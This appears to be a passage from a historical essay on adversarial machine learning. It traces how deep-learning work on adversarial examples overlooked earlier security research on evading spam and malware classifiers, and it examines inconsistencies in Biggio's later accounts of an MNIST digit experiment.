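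Reference lists are still unreliable evidence. The same paper has question marks in two places where citations should be. One follows a mention of a "traditional approach" to inputs that belong to none of a classifier's categories, which Goodfellow and colleagues say other researchers had recently made popular again. So they knew of older work even though its source doesn't appear in their list.

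Mądry and colleagues name malware detection in their opening paragraph as an important use of machine learning where security matters, but their thirty references include none of the papers on evading malware detectors. Their nearest link to the older field is Torkamani's thesis, which they cite without comment in a group of eight works on adversarial examples. Torkamani had written a paper on robust SVMs with Daniel Lowd in 2014, so a reader who followed this reference could have reached the spam research quickly, but nothing in the paper suggests that Mądry and colleagues did.

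Three reference lists can't show what a whole field knew, and Papernot and colleagues are a counterexample from the same period. A count across the several hundred papers that followed would test the general charge much better.

### Why the older work may have been overlooked

Deep-learning researchers often post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before any conference has accepted them. The image paper appeared there in December 2013, but the 2013 evasion paper didn't appear there until August 2017, two months after Mądry and colleagues posted theirs. The evasion paper may have had fewer readers as a result, but people could still find it, since Papernot and colleagues cited it in 2015.

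Separate venues only partly explain why deep learning researchers overlooked the older work. Much of it appeared at meetings on email, data mining or computer security, which people who train image networks had little reason to attend. But Golland's paper was at NIPS and Globerson and Roweis's was at ICML, two of the main conferences for all kinds of machine learning, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the theorem of Xu and colleagues. The security researchers also held their 2007 workshop at NIPS. Anyone who worked on SVMs could have come across this research, though by 2013 many people in deep learning had probably stopped reading about SVMs.

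The two groups also used different words. The title of the 2013 paper refers to "evasion attacks", and its abstract mentions malware in PDF files but neither images nor neural networks. A search for adversarial examples would not have found it easily. Some terms even had conflicting meanings:

- **Targeted.** In the older classification, a targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs or users. Papernot and colleagues used the word for an attack that seeks a particular wrong label. Biggio and Roli add a footnote to warn readers about this.
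- **Adversarial training.** In deep learning this is a defence. Biggio and Roli use "adversarial training examples" for data that an attacker has planted in a training set.

New terminology can also make a known problem look new. Biggio and Roli complain that adversarial examples "seem to be a novel threat" even in malware detection, citing Grosse and colleagues' 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*. Security researchers had been publishing attacks on malware detectors for about a decade by then.

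A simpler explanation is that Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know what image networks learn, and researchers with that question don't usually start by reading about spam filtering. All of these causes are plausible, and they may have acted together, but there is no direct evidence for any of them. Such evidence would have to come from the researchers themselves.

### The digit experiment in later accounts

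The older work comes closest to the altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues with a picture of a 3 that a classifier mistakes for a 7. Biggio's accounts differ on whether that classifier was linear. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues wrote that it was "an SVM with the linear kernel". Biggio and Roli later described the result as the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits "against nonlinear learning algorithms", and in the 2025 lecture, Biggio labels the same experiment "Nonlinear SVM (RBF kernel)".

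The later descriptions could be right if the original text contains a mistake. Biggio and colleagues compare the attack on the digit to a diagram of a classifier with a closed boundary around the malicious class, which a linear classifier can't have, but the comparison may only be an illustration. They give the digit SVM's regularisation setting, C = 1, but no value for γ, which an RBF kernel needs and which they do report for the RBF detectors in the PDF experiments. The copy posted in August 2017, only months before the survey, still has the word "linear". The later accounts are probably wrong, although only the original code could settle it.

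If the classifier was linear, the picture doesn't show that a gradient attack can fool a nonlinear image classifier. Biggio and colleagues still have a good claim to have published gradient attacks on nonlinear models before the image paper, because their PDF experiments attacked RBF SVMs and small neural networks. But the inputs in those experiments were keyword counts, not images.

Biggio's slides also make the two 2013 attacks look more alike than they were. He writes his own as minimizing the score with a change δ no larger than ε, the usual notation in deep learning, and leaves out the mimicry term. He then writes the attack of Szegedy and colleagues as minimizing the loss within a fixed limit ε by gradient descent, but they set no such limit and used L-BFGS. He correctly calls theirs a minimum-distance attack in his timeline, so he probably simplified the formula for the audience.

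A smaller discrepancy concerns the false-alarm rate in the PDF results, which the lecture gives as 1% and the 2013 paper gives as 0.5%. This hardly affects the conclusions, but it is another reason to check claims about priority against the original papers.

### Recognition and joint work

Biggio notes in his lecture that in 2022 ICML gave its Test of Time award to a paper he, Nelson and Laskov had presented there in 2012. Mainstream machine-learning researchers had evidently come to value some of the older security work. But the paper is about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts an SVM's training data, so the award has no bearing on who first discovered what about evasion.

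Researchers from the two fields also began to meet. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, had earlier held a workshop on machine learning and computer security, and Joseph, Laskov, Roli and Tygar, all from the older field, wrote the report on it. The organisers of Dagstuhl's 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning came from both fields.
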